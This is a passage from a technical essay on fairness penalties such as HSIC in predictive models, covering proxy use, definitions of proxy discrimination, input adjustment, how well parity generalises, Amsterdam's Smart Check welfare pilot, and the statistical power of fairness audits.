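In the limit the score is $(x_1-x_2)/2=(u-v)/2$. It does not contain $s$, so it satisfies full demographic parity, and HSIC would be zero with any kernels. Yet $x_2$, which had no weight before, now has a negative weight as large as the positive weight on $x_1$. The model uses $x_2$ as a group marker. A high $x_2$ suggests that $s=+1$, and the negative weight lowers the score to offset this.

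This can give people with identical outcomes different scores. Suppose two people both have $x_1=2$, so both have an outcome of 2. If $x_2$ is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, their scores are 0.5 and 1.5.

In the 2012 experiment by Kamishima and colleagues, a constant that depended on the attribute did the cancelling. Here the model has no access to the attribute, so it has to use a proxy, which cancels less precisely and makes the error 1.5 instead of 1.

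### The implicit guess of the attribute

The same thing happens in flexible models. Let $f_0(x)$ be the most accurate prediction without a penalty, and let $e(x)=\mathbb{E}[s\mid x]$ be the best guess of the attribute from the inputs. The most accurate predictor with no covariance between prediction and attribute is

$$f(x)=f_0(x)-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_0,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,\big(e(x)-\bar e\big).$$

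Each person's score moves in proportion to how strongly their inputs suggest one group or the other. The penalised kernel regression had the same form, an ordinary model minus a multiple of a model that predicts the attribute.

For full demographic parity, Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove a similar result for two groups under mild conditions. The most accurate predictor that satisfies parity without access to $s$ depends on the inputs only through the ordinary prediction and

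$$\Delta(x)\propto\frac{P(s=1\mid x)}{p_1}-\frac{P(s=2\mid x)}{p_2},$$

where $s$ labels the groups 1 and 2, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their shares. So if two applicants have the same ordinary prediction, the only thing that can separate their final scores is what their inputs reveal about their group. Applicants whose inputs reveal nothing keep their ordinary prediction. Divol and Gaucher conclude that such a predictor indirectly implements disparate treatment.

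The theorem covers exact parity. Generali Lince and colleagues extend it to partial penalties and show that the choice of penalty also determines whose predictions change. Suppose an applicant with a prediction of 80 is paired with an applicant from the other side with a prediction of 60, and the first applicant's inputs are three times as revealing ($|\Delta|$ is 3 for the first and 1 for the second). A penalty on the squared distance between the two sides' predictions, with a weight of 1, changes the predictions to 68 and 64. A penalty on the share of people treated differently either changes both to 65 or leaves both alone, depending on its weight. The first penalty changes everyone's prediction slightly, while the second produces parity for some people and leaves the rest of the predictions unchanged. Under either penalty, any change is larger for the applicant whose inputs are more revealing.

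These results describe the best possible predictors, and a trained network may not find them. Evidence that networks behave similarly comes from Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*. Their penalty was the squared difference between two groups' average outputs, which is the linear HSIC penalty without its factor for group size. They trained networks on the CelebA face images for 72 pairs of target and protected attribute, with 12 penalty weights each. In 71 of the 72, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to recover from the network's last layer. (*FairSplit* found no such increase with an HSIC penalty on the Adult census data, so it may not be general.)

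They then built a network that guesses the attribute openly. It had one output $f$ for the task and a second output $g$ for the protected attribute, and they combined the two as

$$F(x)=f(x)+a_1\,g(x)+a_2,$$

choosing $a_1$ and $a_2$ on validation data. This network reached about the same accuracy as the penalised one at any given gap. On some tasks, it also closely reproduced the penalised network's decisions. The result is convincing for faces, where a network can recognise sex with about 98% accuracy. In lending data, where proxies are weaker, the guess would be worse and the resulting scores less accurate.

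### Who loses within each group

The cancelling-proxy example involves a harm that comparisons between groups cannot detect. Suppose two members of the lower-scoring group both have an outcome of 0. One has $x_2=1$, which is more typical of the other group, and gets a score of −0.5. The other has $x_2=-2$ and gets a score of 1. The penalty is supposed to help this group, but it disadvantages the member whose $x_2$ resembles the other group's.

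If $u$ and $v$ are normally distributed, the model in the limit ranks a quarter of same-group pairs in the wrong order. The model without a penalty ranks all of these pairs correctly. The model that uses $s$ openly does too, because it subtracts the same amount from everyone in a group.

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) argued that methods that use the protected attribute in training but not in prediction still treat groups differently, harm some people within each group, and generally lose more accuracy than necessary. In their synthetic experiment, a classifier trained this way discriminated by hair length, a proxy for gender. They would rather developers openly applied a different threshold to each group.

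Divol and Gaucher show that if the ordinary predictor violates parity and no one's group can be determined with certainty from their inputs, then no predictor without access to $s$ can satisfy parity and keep the original order within groups. Their definition counts ties as a failure, so a model that gives everyone the same score also fails, even though it reverses no pairs. A better penalty or a more careful fit can therefore reduce the reversals, but it cannot achieve parity while fully preserving the order within groups.

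*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives an example of a model that satisfies parity by favouring people in academic sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over people in machine learning. A woman in machine learning is then worse off than she would be without the correction. The paper warns that this could worsen the injustice the correction is meant to address, presumably because it rewards women for staying in the fields they are already in.

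With a single attribute column and kernel ridge regression, a developer can calculate how much the penalty changes each applicant's score and look for members of the disadvantaged group who lose points.

### Whether this counts as proxy discrimination

Tschantz (2022) surveys the rival definitions in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* and concludes that the term covers several related concerns and has no single clear meaning. The model with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 counts as proxy discrimination under some of these definitions but not others.

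If the test is unequal outcomes, the model passes. Tschantz calls this element "bottom line impact", an association between the predictions and the attribute, and this model has none. In general, a penalty with a linear kernel on the predictions guarantees the absence of an association only for averages.

The model fails if the test is whether it uses a proxy. Under the definition by Datta and colleagues that Tschantz describes, a model uses a proxy if an input is closely associated with the protected attribute and changing that input, with the others fixed, can change the prediction. Raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the score by 0.5. Because $x_2$ is only partly associated with $s$ (a correlation of 0.71), the model's proxy use is also a matter of degree.

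But a definition based on use alone is too broad. Tschantz gives the example of a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia from a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, which is associated with race. It would be odd to call that proxy discrimination, because the test bears directly on the outcome. The same reasoning applies to the input $x_1$. Prince and Schwarcz avoid this problem by counting the use of an input as proxy discrimination only if the model uses it because of its link to the protected attribute. By this definition, the penalty creates proxy discrimination in the model with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ where there was none, because it gives $x_2$ weight only for the information it carries about the group.

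The answer is more complicated under causal definitions. Suppose the attribute causes both inputs, so that changing $s$ from −1 to +1 for one person raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 2 each. In the penalised model, the increase in $x_1$ adds a point to the score and the increase in $x_2$ subtracts one, so the attribute has no total effect on anyone's score. Someone who regards the path through $x_1$ as legitimate and the path through $x_2$ as illegitimate would still object to the penalised model and accept the ordinary one. Kilbertus and colleagues consider the total effect of changing the proxy instead of the attribute, and $x_2$ fails that test.

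Now suppose $x_2$ and $s$ are related only because both depend on the family's country of origin. Changing $s$ alone would raise $x_1$ by 2, leave $x_2$ unchanged, and raise the score by 1. The data would look the same in both cases, so a penalty on statistical dependence cannot distinguish them. A developer who needs a causal guarantee also has to defend a causal model.

Some definitions require a much tighter link between proxy and attribute:

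- In EU law, a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic makes a decision inherently discriminatory. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) cites the *Dekker* case of 1990, in which the court treated a decision based on pregnancy as discrimination by sex. The input $x_2$ is far from being linked that closely. But if a model did use pregnancy, equal average scores for men and women would not obviously be a defence.
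- Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, require logical certainty. They call a decision proxy discrimination if every set of facts sufficient to explain it either mentions the attribute or applies only to people who share it. If $u$ and $v$ are normal, no values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ settle the group with certainty, so the example contains no proxy discrimination in their sense.

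These disagreements also affect audits. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a test that regresses prices on the rating factors with and without race and compares the coefficients. An auditor who has all the inputs and applies this test to the scores in the example gets coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5 both times, because the inputs determine the score exactly. The test therefore detects no shift, although $x_2$ works purely as a group marker. A second test in the same paper measures how well the inputs jointly predict race. It would flag the example, since the two inputs explain two-thirds of the variance in $s$, but this shows only that proxy discrimination is possible.

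Courts haven't settled on a definition of proxy discrimination either. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports that US courts have treated ancestry and geographic location as proxies for race, but not pending criminal charges or certain hairstyles associated with race. It argues that choosing a definition is a political judgement that developers now make by intuition. A developer should at least write down which definition the penalty is meant to satisfy, because "the model is free of proxy discrimination" has no fixed meaning.

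### The reply that offsetting is the purpose

A defender of the penalty can say that the model is doing what it should. If the recorded outcome is biased in favour of one group, a fair score has to offset that bias, and a model without access to the protected attribute can do so only through proxies.

The example supports this if the true quantity is $u$ and the recorded outcome $x_1=s+u$ adds a point for one group and subtracts a point for the other. Measured against $u$, the ordinary model and a model that drops both proxies each have a mean squared error of 1, while the penalised model in the limit has an error of 0.5. Two people with the same $x_1$ should get different scores, because $u$ is higher for the person whose group lost a point.

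Complete parity still overcorrects. The best linear predictor of $u$ has weights of 2/3 and −1/3, which the penalty produces at $\eta=3$, and its error is 1/3. It leaves a third of the original gap because the guess of $s$ is unreliable, and using it to make a full correction would add more error from noise than it would remove from bias.

The penalty improves comparisons between groups, but the harm within groups also remains. Among people with the same $s$, the recorded outcome already ranks everyone correctly by $u$, and using $x_2$ disturbs that ranking. Subtracting $s$ openly would recover $u$ exactly and avoid both problems, which is the strongest point in favour of Lipton and colleagues' position.

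So the reply is right if the recorded gap is an error and nobody may use the attribute directly. But if the recorded outcomes are accurate, the same model gives people with identical prospects different scores only because of their apparent group.

### Removing or cleaning the inputs

The most direct alternative is to remove proxies before training. In the example, removing only $x_2$ changes nothing if there is no penalty, because its weight was already zero, so the gap stays at 2. With a penalty, removing $x_2$ raises the error at parity from 1.5 to 2, because the model can then reduce the gap only by shrinking the weight on $x_1$.

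Removing $x_1$ alone is arguably worse. The ordinary model then gives $x_2$ a weight of 0.5 and has a group gap of 1, and it predicts the outcome only through group membership. A developer who removes inputs in order of their association with the attribute can easily remove $x_1$ first, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally associated with $s$. In their experiments, Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest predictors of the attribute one at a time. A developer can do the same but should also record how much each removed input contributed to predicting the outcome.

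Cleaning keeps the inputs but removes the attribute's influence from them. Subtracting each group's average from its inputs turns $x_1$ into $u$ and $x_2$ into $v$, and a model that predicts $u$ achieves parity, with an error of 1. But cleaning requires knowing $s$ for every new applicant. It also equalises only the averages of the inputs, and it failed in the synthetic example from Li and colleagues.

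Another version needs the attribute only in training. The developer includes $s$ as an input, fits the model, and then gives everyone the same value of $s$ when using it. Including $s$ in training removes the benefit of using other inputs as substitutes for it. If $x_2$ were the only other input, its weight would fall from 0.5 to 0, because it would add no information about the outcome beyond what $s$ provides. If $x_1$ is available, however, the weights stay at 1 and 0, and the full gap of 2 remains. This method prevents the model from using an input merely as a group marker but does not address unequal outcomes, so it is close to the opposite of the dependence penalty.

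*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* objects, more fundamentally, that all cleaning methods assume race can be separated from its proxies. Its example is Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India. In 1920, when federal law restricted naturalisation by race, an Oregon court ruled that Thind could become a US citizen. The government appealed, and the question put to the Supreme Court described Thind by caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace. If officials have used such characteristics to decide a person's race, it is unclear what would be left of race after subtracting them. The objection counts against calling the cleaned inputs "race-neutral", though it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

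### Testing and adjusting single features

Sharma proposes a test for single features and a way to adjust the ones that fail. The test divides a feature's values into regions, for example tenths of the population, and finds the region with the highest share of group members. The feature is a proxy if that share reaches

$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the population and $B$ is the factor by which a region must multiply the odds of membership. With $B=19$, the threshold is 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.37 for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would make proxies for the small group much harder to detect, because a feature would have to multiply the odds by about 614 to reach it.

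The choice of $B$ largely determines which features count as proxies. The surname in the first section multiplied the odds by ten, so at $B=19$ it would not count as a proxy. Sharma leaves $B$ to the company and suggests using features that practitioners already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. That is practical, but it makes the definition depend on current practice.

A test that looks for the most revealing region finds proxies that averages miss. In a synthetic feature with group members concentrated in one small region, their highest share in any region was 0.91, although the feature's correlation with the group was 0.02. Its distance correlation, a measure closely related to HSIC, was 0.17. On the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. A developer who uses HSIC to screen inputs one at a time could overlook such regions,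 particularly in rare categories. When a region has few records, chance can produce a high share, so Sharma recommends comparing a lower confidence bound with the threshold. Imputed group labels need a lower threshold, and the test fails if the feature being tested, such as postcode, was also used to impute them.

If a feature fails, the developer can adjust it instead of removing it:

$$x_{\text{adj}}=x_p+g(x_o).$$

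Here $x_p$ is the proxy, $x_o$ holds the features that passed the test, and $g$ is a model trained to reduce the highest share while keeping the correction small. The attribute is needed only for training.

In the synthetic tests, adjustment reduced the highest share by 35% to 72%, and every flagged feature then passed. When the proxy was strongly predictive, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that removal would have lost. In California census records, Sharma flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race alone", which makes up 11.7% of the data. Removing education lowered the model's chance of ranking a random high earner above a random low earner from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version kept about three-quarters of education's contribution while reducing the implied $B$ from 3.2 to 1.4. Adding enough random noise to get the same reduction eliminated the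 contribution.

These results are promising for the narrow problem of single features, but the real-data example is mild. Sharma set $B$ to 3 in that example. With $B$ at 19, the threshold would have been 0.72 and education would have passed unadjusted. The tests also measured accuracy and the share of group members, not the gap between the groups' predictions, so they don't show whether the adjusted models treat the groups more equally. Upstart funded the research and has a commercial interest in the methods, with patent applications pending, so independent tests would be valuable.

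The adjustment also resembles the cancelling it might seem to replace. The correction $g(x_o)$ can lower a feature's link to the group only if the other features carry information about the group, and Sharma deliberately included two such features in the synthetic data. The attribute is therefore guessed while the inputs are being prepared, rather than inside the model. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, if $u$ and $v$ are normal, about 99% of people in the top tenth of either input have $s=+1$, so both inputs fail at $B=19$ and no unflagged feature remains for the method to use.

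### Combinations that pass one at a time

Features that pass individually can still reveal group membership when combined. Suppose ten features each double the odds of belonging to a group that makes up 3% of the population, and are independent of one another among both members and non-members. Each feature passes easily at $B=19$, but having all ten multiplies the odds by 1,024, which raises the probability of membership from 3% to 97%.

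Features can also reveal the attribute together when each alone carries no information about it. Suppose $x_3$ and $x_4$ are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the attribute is their product. Knowing one feature leaves the probability of either attribute value at one half, but knowing both determines the attribute. In a more realistic example from Tschantz, the language someone speaks at home is much more informative about whether they are an immigrant once the country is known.

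Sonna and Grastien define proxies as features that reveal the protected attribute only in a certain context. In the German Credit data, none of the applicants for car loans were single women, so among these applicants, being single implies being a man. They describe a man whose loan was approved because he was single and wanted a car, and because of his age, savings and loan duration. They classify the decision as proxy discrimination because the explanation could apply only to men. Single women who want cars do exist, so the example also shows how a small sample can make a chance pattern look like a rule.

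A developer therefore also needs a joint test, such as the model that Ceccon and colleagues train to predict the attribute from all the inputs. But a high score on the joint test doesn't show which input to remove, and removing any of them may be unacceptable. Sharma points out that if creditworthiness differs between groups, features that predict it well will probably reveal group membership when combined, and leaves that problem to methods that address disparate impact. The dependence penalty is one of those methods. It can limit a combination's effect on the predictions without anyone identifying the combination, but it may do so by giving more weight to features that the single-feature test flagged. A developer who uses both should repeat the comparison of weights after adding the penalty, and treat any flagged input whose influence has grown or changed sign as a likely group marker.

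## What the guarantee covers and how to check it in use

For kernel regression, the algebra gives the exact gap that remains between groups, but only for the people in the training data. A lender needs to know about the people who will apply next year. To cover them, the guarantee has to carry over from the sample to the population, from an HSIC value to a gap in scores, from scores to decisions, and from one period or place to another. Each step needs its own assumption, and any of these assumptions can fail while the penalty measured in training stays close to zero.

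### From the training sample to the population

The 2022 journal version of *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* includes consistency results for both prediction error and fairness, meaning that sample values approach the population values as the sample grows. *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (2018) derives bounds that support consistency for a related approach, which keeps prediction errors roughly equal across groups. Such results normally assume that the training records are drawn independently from the population the model will serve. A lender that knows outcomes only for people it approved does not meet that assumption.

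Consistency also does not tell a developer whether a particular sample is large enough. Gretton and colleagues proved an explicit bound in 2005. For a fixed model and non-negative kernels that never exceed 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}-\mathrm{HSIC}\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\alpha)}{0.24\,n}}+\frac{C}{n},$$

where $C$ is a constant. With 10,000 people and 95% confidence, the first term is 0.045. For two equal groups and linear kernels, an HSIC of 0.045 corresponds to a gap of 85 percentage points, so the bound rules out almost nothing. It is this weak because it has to hold for every possible distribution. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the gap in approval rates would be about 2 points either side of the estimate, which is a good reason to measure the gap directly.

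Both calculations assume that the model was fixed before anyone looked at the data. Penalised training breaks this assumption because it adjusts the model until the dependence in that same data is small. *Fairness-Aware Learning with Restriction of Universal Dependency using f-Divergences* (2015) calls the dependence in the population "generalization dependency" and notes that nobody can evaluate it directly. *Toward Learning Trustworthily from Data Combining Privacy, Fairness, and Explainability* notes that even an infinite penalty weight does not guarantee parity on new data.

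The penalised kernel model, which subtracts a multiple of $\hat s$, its own prediction of the attribute, shows how large this problem can be. Let $v$ be the covariance between $\hat s$ and the attribute in the training data, and $v_{\text{new}}$ the same covariance among new people. If the ordinary model has the same gap in both samples, the share of the gap that remains among new people is

$$1-\frac{\eta\,v_{\text{new}}}{1+\eta v}.$$

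Suppose the groups are equal in size and a flexible model has memorised the group of every person in the training data, so $v=0.25$, but $v_{\text{new}}$ is only 0.15. At $\eta=36$, 10% of the gap remains in the training data and 46% remains among new people. Raising $\eta$ further cannot reduce the gap among new people below 40%. A developer who sees this pattern should increase the ridge parameter $\lambda$ or use a smoother kernel, so that the model learns a relation between inputs and attribute that also holds for new people.

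### From HSIC to a gap between groups

*FairSplit* gives a theorem that turns an HSIC value into a limit on the gap. It applies to a network that computes an embedding $z$ and then a linear output layer. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two groups' average raw outputs, before the network converts them to probabilities. Then

$$\Delta\le c_G\,B\,\sqrt{Kd}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(z,s)}.$$

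HSIC here uses linear kernels and one indicator per group. The output layer can amplify a difference in the embedding by at most $B\sqrt{Kd}$, where $K$ is the number of outputs, $d$ is the number of embedding dimensions the layer uses, and $B$ is its largest absolute weight. The remaining factor, $c_G$, depends on the number of groups and the sizes of the two smallest.

For two groups with shares $p$ and $q$, the formula for $c_G$ simplifies to $1/(\sqrt2\,pq)$. As with HSIC on the predictions, a given gap produces less covariance when one group is rare, so the same HSIC value allows a larger gap. Take a network with one output, 64 dimensions, a largest weight of 0.5 and an HSIC of 0.0001:

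| Share of the smaller group | $c_G$ | Largest possible gap in log-odds | Equivalent change from a probability of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 0.11 | to 53% |
| 5% | 14.9 | 0.60 | to 64% |
| 1% | 71.4 | 2.9 | to 95% |

The theorem needs a linear output layer because linear HSIC compares only the groups' average embeddings. Suppose an embedding has one dimension, which is always 0 in group B and is +1 or −1 with equal probability in group A. Both averages are 0, so linear HSIC and the gap in any linear output are also zero. But an output layer that squares the embedding would give everyone in A a score of 1 and everyone in B a score of 0. In practice, FairSplit can still reduce the parity gap with a non-linear layer. On the CelebA face images, it reduced the gap from 53.7 to 23.1 points, compared with 18.3 points for its linear version.

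On test data, the bound was 2.0 times the real gap for Adult, 2.4 times for CelebA and 14.3 times for COMPAS, where the smallest of four groups made up 5%. Calculating the bound requires the same attribute labels as calculating the gap, so an auditor who has the labels should report the gap itself. The theorem is more useful for showing a developer what makes a gap possible. One lemma in its proof also applies to any model if HSIC is measured on the outputs instead of the embedding. For two groups, the lemma gives the exact gap in average outputs, so a developer who penalises outputs does not need the looser bound.

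### From scores to decisions

These results concern average scores, not the decisions based on them. As in the earlier example of a lender with a cut-off, groups can have equal average scores but unequal approval rates. In the COMPAS results in *FairSplit*, the largest gap between any two groups was 1.2 points when averaged over all cut-offs, so the groups' average predicted probabilities also differed by no more than 1.2 points. But the gap in decisions was 16.8 points at a cut-off of 0.5 and 32.9 points at the worst cut-off. This is probably because the model gave most people similar scores, so a small shift moved many of them across the cut-off.

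A model's predictions can also meet a parity constraint that the real outcomes do not. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) studies systems that make predictions and then choose the best decisions subject to equal predicted outcomes across groups. On real income data, the constraint appeared to eliminate the disparity, but about a third of it remained when measured against the true outcomes. The paper proves that collecting more data does not solve this problem.

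Staff overrides further weaken the link between scores and decisions. Suppose a model recommends approving half of each group, but staff approve 10% of the rejected applicants in group A and 4% of those in group B, and reject 5% of the approved applicants in A and 8% of those in B. The final approval rates are 52.5% and 48%, a 4.5-point gap that can't be detected from the model's output alone. To rely on the penalty, the lender has to assume that overrides are equally common in both groups, and it can check this only if it records the model's recommendation and the final decision separately.

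### From one period or place to the next

Parity can disappear without any change to the model. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider what happens when base rates change but people with a given outcome in a given group look the same to the model as before. If a share $\pi$ of a group repays, its approval rate is

$$\pi\times\text{approval rate of repayers}+(1-\pi)\times\text{approval rate of defaulters}.$$

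Suppose 80% of group A repay, and the lender approves 80% of A's repayers and 30% of its defaulters. In group B, 60% repay, and the lender approves 90% of repayers and 40% of defaulters. Both groups have an approval rate of 70%. If a recession cuts B's repayment rate to 50%, its approval rate falls to 65%, 5 points below A's.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier cannot satisfy parity under two different sets of base rates unless the changes happen to offset each other. In the example they do offset if repayment falls by 10 points in both groups, because both approval rates then fall to 65%. (They also remark that parity survives if base rates change in the same proportion, which is not generally true. A fall of one tenth in both groups would leave approval rates of 66% and 67%.)

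Equalised odds would still hold after this kind of change, since it compares people with the same outcome. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for embeddings. This is an advantage for a lender that expects repayment rates to change, but it depends on future defaulters resembling earlier ones. In a recession, people with good records may start to default, and then neither criterion is guaranteed to hold.

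A penalised model can also be affected by changes that would not affect an unpenalised one. In the earlier example with two proxies, $x_1=s+u$ and $x_2=s+v$, the penalised score was $(x_1-x_2)/2$, in which $s$ cancelled out. Suppose people move house and the second proxy becomes less informative, so that $x_2=0.5s+v$. The score now contains $0.25s$, and a gap of 0.5 appears. The unpenalised model gave $x_2$ no weight, so this change would not have affected it. If $x_1$ weakens by the same amount instead, the penalised score contains $-0.25s$ and the gap reverses, so the penalised model disadvantages the group that the unpenalised model favoured.

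The same risk arises when a company uses a model in a new place. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained models to predict income on census data from California and tested them on 11 other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents were White. It measured how far each model's unfairness in a new state was from the level chosen in advance. The paper's own method, STABLE, stayed closest to that level. A competing method, Shifty, was the least unfair but was furthest from the chosen level, and it lost a lot of accuracy. The measure therefore treats a model that is fairer than promised as a failure. Most people affected by the model would disagree, though a developer who gave up accuracy for that extra fairness might not.

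### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a corrected model on live cases and published unusually detailed results. The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications using 15 inputs, which did not include sex, nationality or age, and flagged applications that seemed to need investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an analysis of the model and its results, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project.

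The city wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of people in each group. In a first test on past applications, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then changed the weights of records in the training data, and most of the difference by nationality disappeared. It did not try to correct other differences.

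The live pilot ran in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the first version had wrongly flagged men more often. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

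Nobody has established why the bias reversed. More than half of the training records carried the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off of 0.56 was therefore too low, which could explain the excess flags but not how they were distributed between groups. Like parity, the city's fairness measure depends on base rates, so a change in who applied could have shifted it.

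Chance could also explain the 22% difference. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the 95% interval for the ratio between women and men would run from 0.92 to 1.61. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the interval would run from 1.01 to 1.47. A 22% difference is therefore close to the limit of what a pilot of this size could detect. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which seems statistically reasonable, though the people being tested were real applicants.

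The Amsterdam case is only indirect evidence about the HSIC penalty, because the city used a different correction and a different definition of fairness. But both corrections depend on past records being representative of future applicants, and in Amsterdam a good result before launch could not show that they were.

### An audit of live decisions

Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. A developer can at least find it early with an audit. This requires a sample of recent applicants, including rejected ones, with self-reported attribute labels. The developer must not have used these records to fit the model, choose $\eta$ or pick a cut-off. If no data set links decisions to the attribute, the auditor can only report a range of possible gaps, as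 Ramineni and colleagues did.

The main results should be each group's selection rate and average score, and the gaps between groups, all with confidence intervals. The auditor should calculate them for both the model's recommendations and the final decisions, because the two can differ. With Smart Check, according to *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

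An auditor can compare selection rates as soon as the decisions are made, whereas comparing error rates may require years of repayment data. The audit should still add error rates when they become available, because enforcing parity can make them less equal, as it did on the Adult data. On Dutch census data, Parikh and colleagues made a network's embedding nearly independent of the attribute. This reduced the parity gap from 30 points to 1, but the gap in error rates rose from 5 points to 31.

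HSIC belongs in the report as a check for differences that averages miss, with a Gaussian kernel on the scores and a note of its width. Because chance alone makes the estimate positive, the auditor needs a permutation test to interpret it:

1. Calculate HSIC between the scores and the true attribute labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the people in the sample and calculate HSIC again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.
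4. Add one to the number of shuffles with an HSIC at least as large as the real one, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

Shuffling the group labels breaks any link between score and group but keeps the group sizes and the distribution of scores, so the shuffled HSIC values have the same upward bias as the real value would have under independence. In the earlier example with four people, predictions of 3, 5, 1 and 3 gave a linear HSIC of 0.25. Four of the six ways to assign the labels give this value, so the exact p-value is 4/6, or about 0.67. To test equalised odds, the auditor shuffles group labels only among people with the same outcome.

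The test is valid only on held-out data. The penalty has already pushed HSIC down in the training data, so a large p-value there would show only that the optimiser worked.

The developer should also archive the model, the cut-off and the list of records used for training. Amsterdam could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test sets when journalists asked for further analysis. The city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals, which is a useful way to allow outside checks without releasing personal data, although outsiders still have to trust the totals.

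### How large a gap an audit can miss

Suppose a lender approves about half of its applicants, and an auditor tests for a difference in approval rates at the usual 5% significance level. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n\,pq}},$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the audit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

| People in the audit | Equal groups | One group 5% | One group 2.5% |
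|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 7.0 points | 16 points | 22 points |
| 10,000 | 2.8 points | 6.4 points | 9.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.9 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |

An audit of 1,600 people would miss a 16-point gap one time in five if the minority group makes up 5% of them, and it would miss smaller gaps more often. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 19,600 people if the groups are equal in size and about 103,000 if one group makes up 5%. If the auditor knows people's groups before drawing the sample, drawing equal numbers from each group brings the total back to about 19,600.

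For rare decisions, gaps in percentage points are smaller, but relative differences can still be large. If a system flags 7% of people and the two groups are the same size, an audit of 1,600 people can reliably detect only gaps of about 3.6 points or more. The audit could easily miss that a system flagged one group 40% more often than the other.

A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of parity. Suppose an audit of 1,600 people finds approval rates of 54% in the majority and 50% in a 5% minority. The p-value is about 0.5, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from −7 to +15 points, so the data are consistent both with no gap and with one that most regulators would want to know about. With a linear kernel on the scores, even a very large audit tests only whether the groups' average scores are equal.

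It is also odd to test a penalised model for exact independence, because at a finite $\eta$ the penalty leaves part of the gap in place by design. In a large enough audit, the test would almost certainly reject independence even if the gap were trivial. It is better to test whether the gap is small enough. The lender sets a tolerance in advance, say 5 points, and the model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within 5 points of zero. This is equivalent to a test at the 5% level that puts the burden of proof on the lender, so a small audit makes it harder for the model to pass rather than easier. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about 3,400 people when the groups are equal in size and 18,000 when the minority is 5%.

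### Small groups and repeated audits

Checking intersections matters because a correction for one attribute can worsen bias on another. After Amsterdam reweighted its data by nationality, Lighthouse Reports found that the difference in false positive rates between parents and other applicants had grown. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city, had also warned that a model with no overall bias against migrants could still be unfair to migrant women.

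The number of comparisons grows quickly as attributes are combined. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations. If an auditor compares each with everyone else at the 5% level and no real differences exist, about 1.5 comparisons on average will be significant by chance. Dividing the significance level by 30 controls these false positives but makes real gaps in small groups even harder to find. It seems best to choose a few combinations in advance for formal tests, publish confidence intervals for the rest, and collect more data where an interval is too wide.

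One audit is weak evidence about the following year, so the developer should repeat it regularly, for example every quarter, and also after any change to the cut-off, the inputs, the marketing or the staff's instructions. At each audit, the developer should also retrain the model that predicts the attribute from the inputs, because a change in its accuracy is an early sign that the proxies have shifted. With a test at the 5% level every quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% in a year and 46% in three years. The lender should therefore decide beforehand how to respond to a failed test, for example by testing a second, larger sample before withdrawing the model.

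Combining four quarterly audits of 1,600 people halves the detectable gap for a 5% minority, from 16 points to 8. But the combined figure is an average over the year. If the model favoured one group by 10 points for six months and the other by 10 points for the next six, the average gap would be zero, so the auditor should plot the quarterly gaps as well.

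## Using the penalty in lending, insurance and hiring

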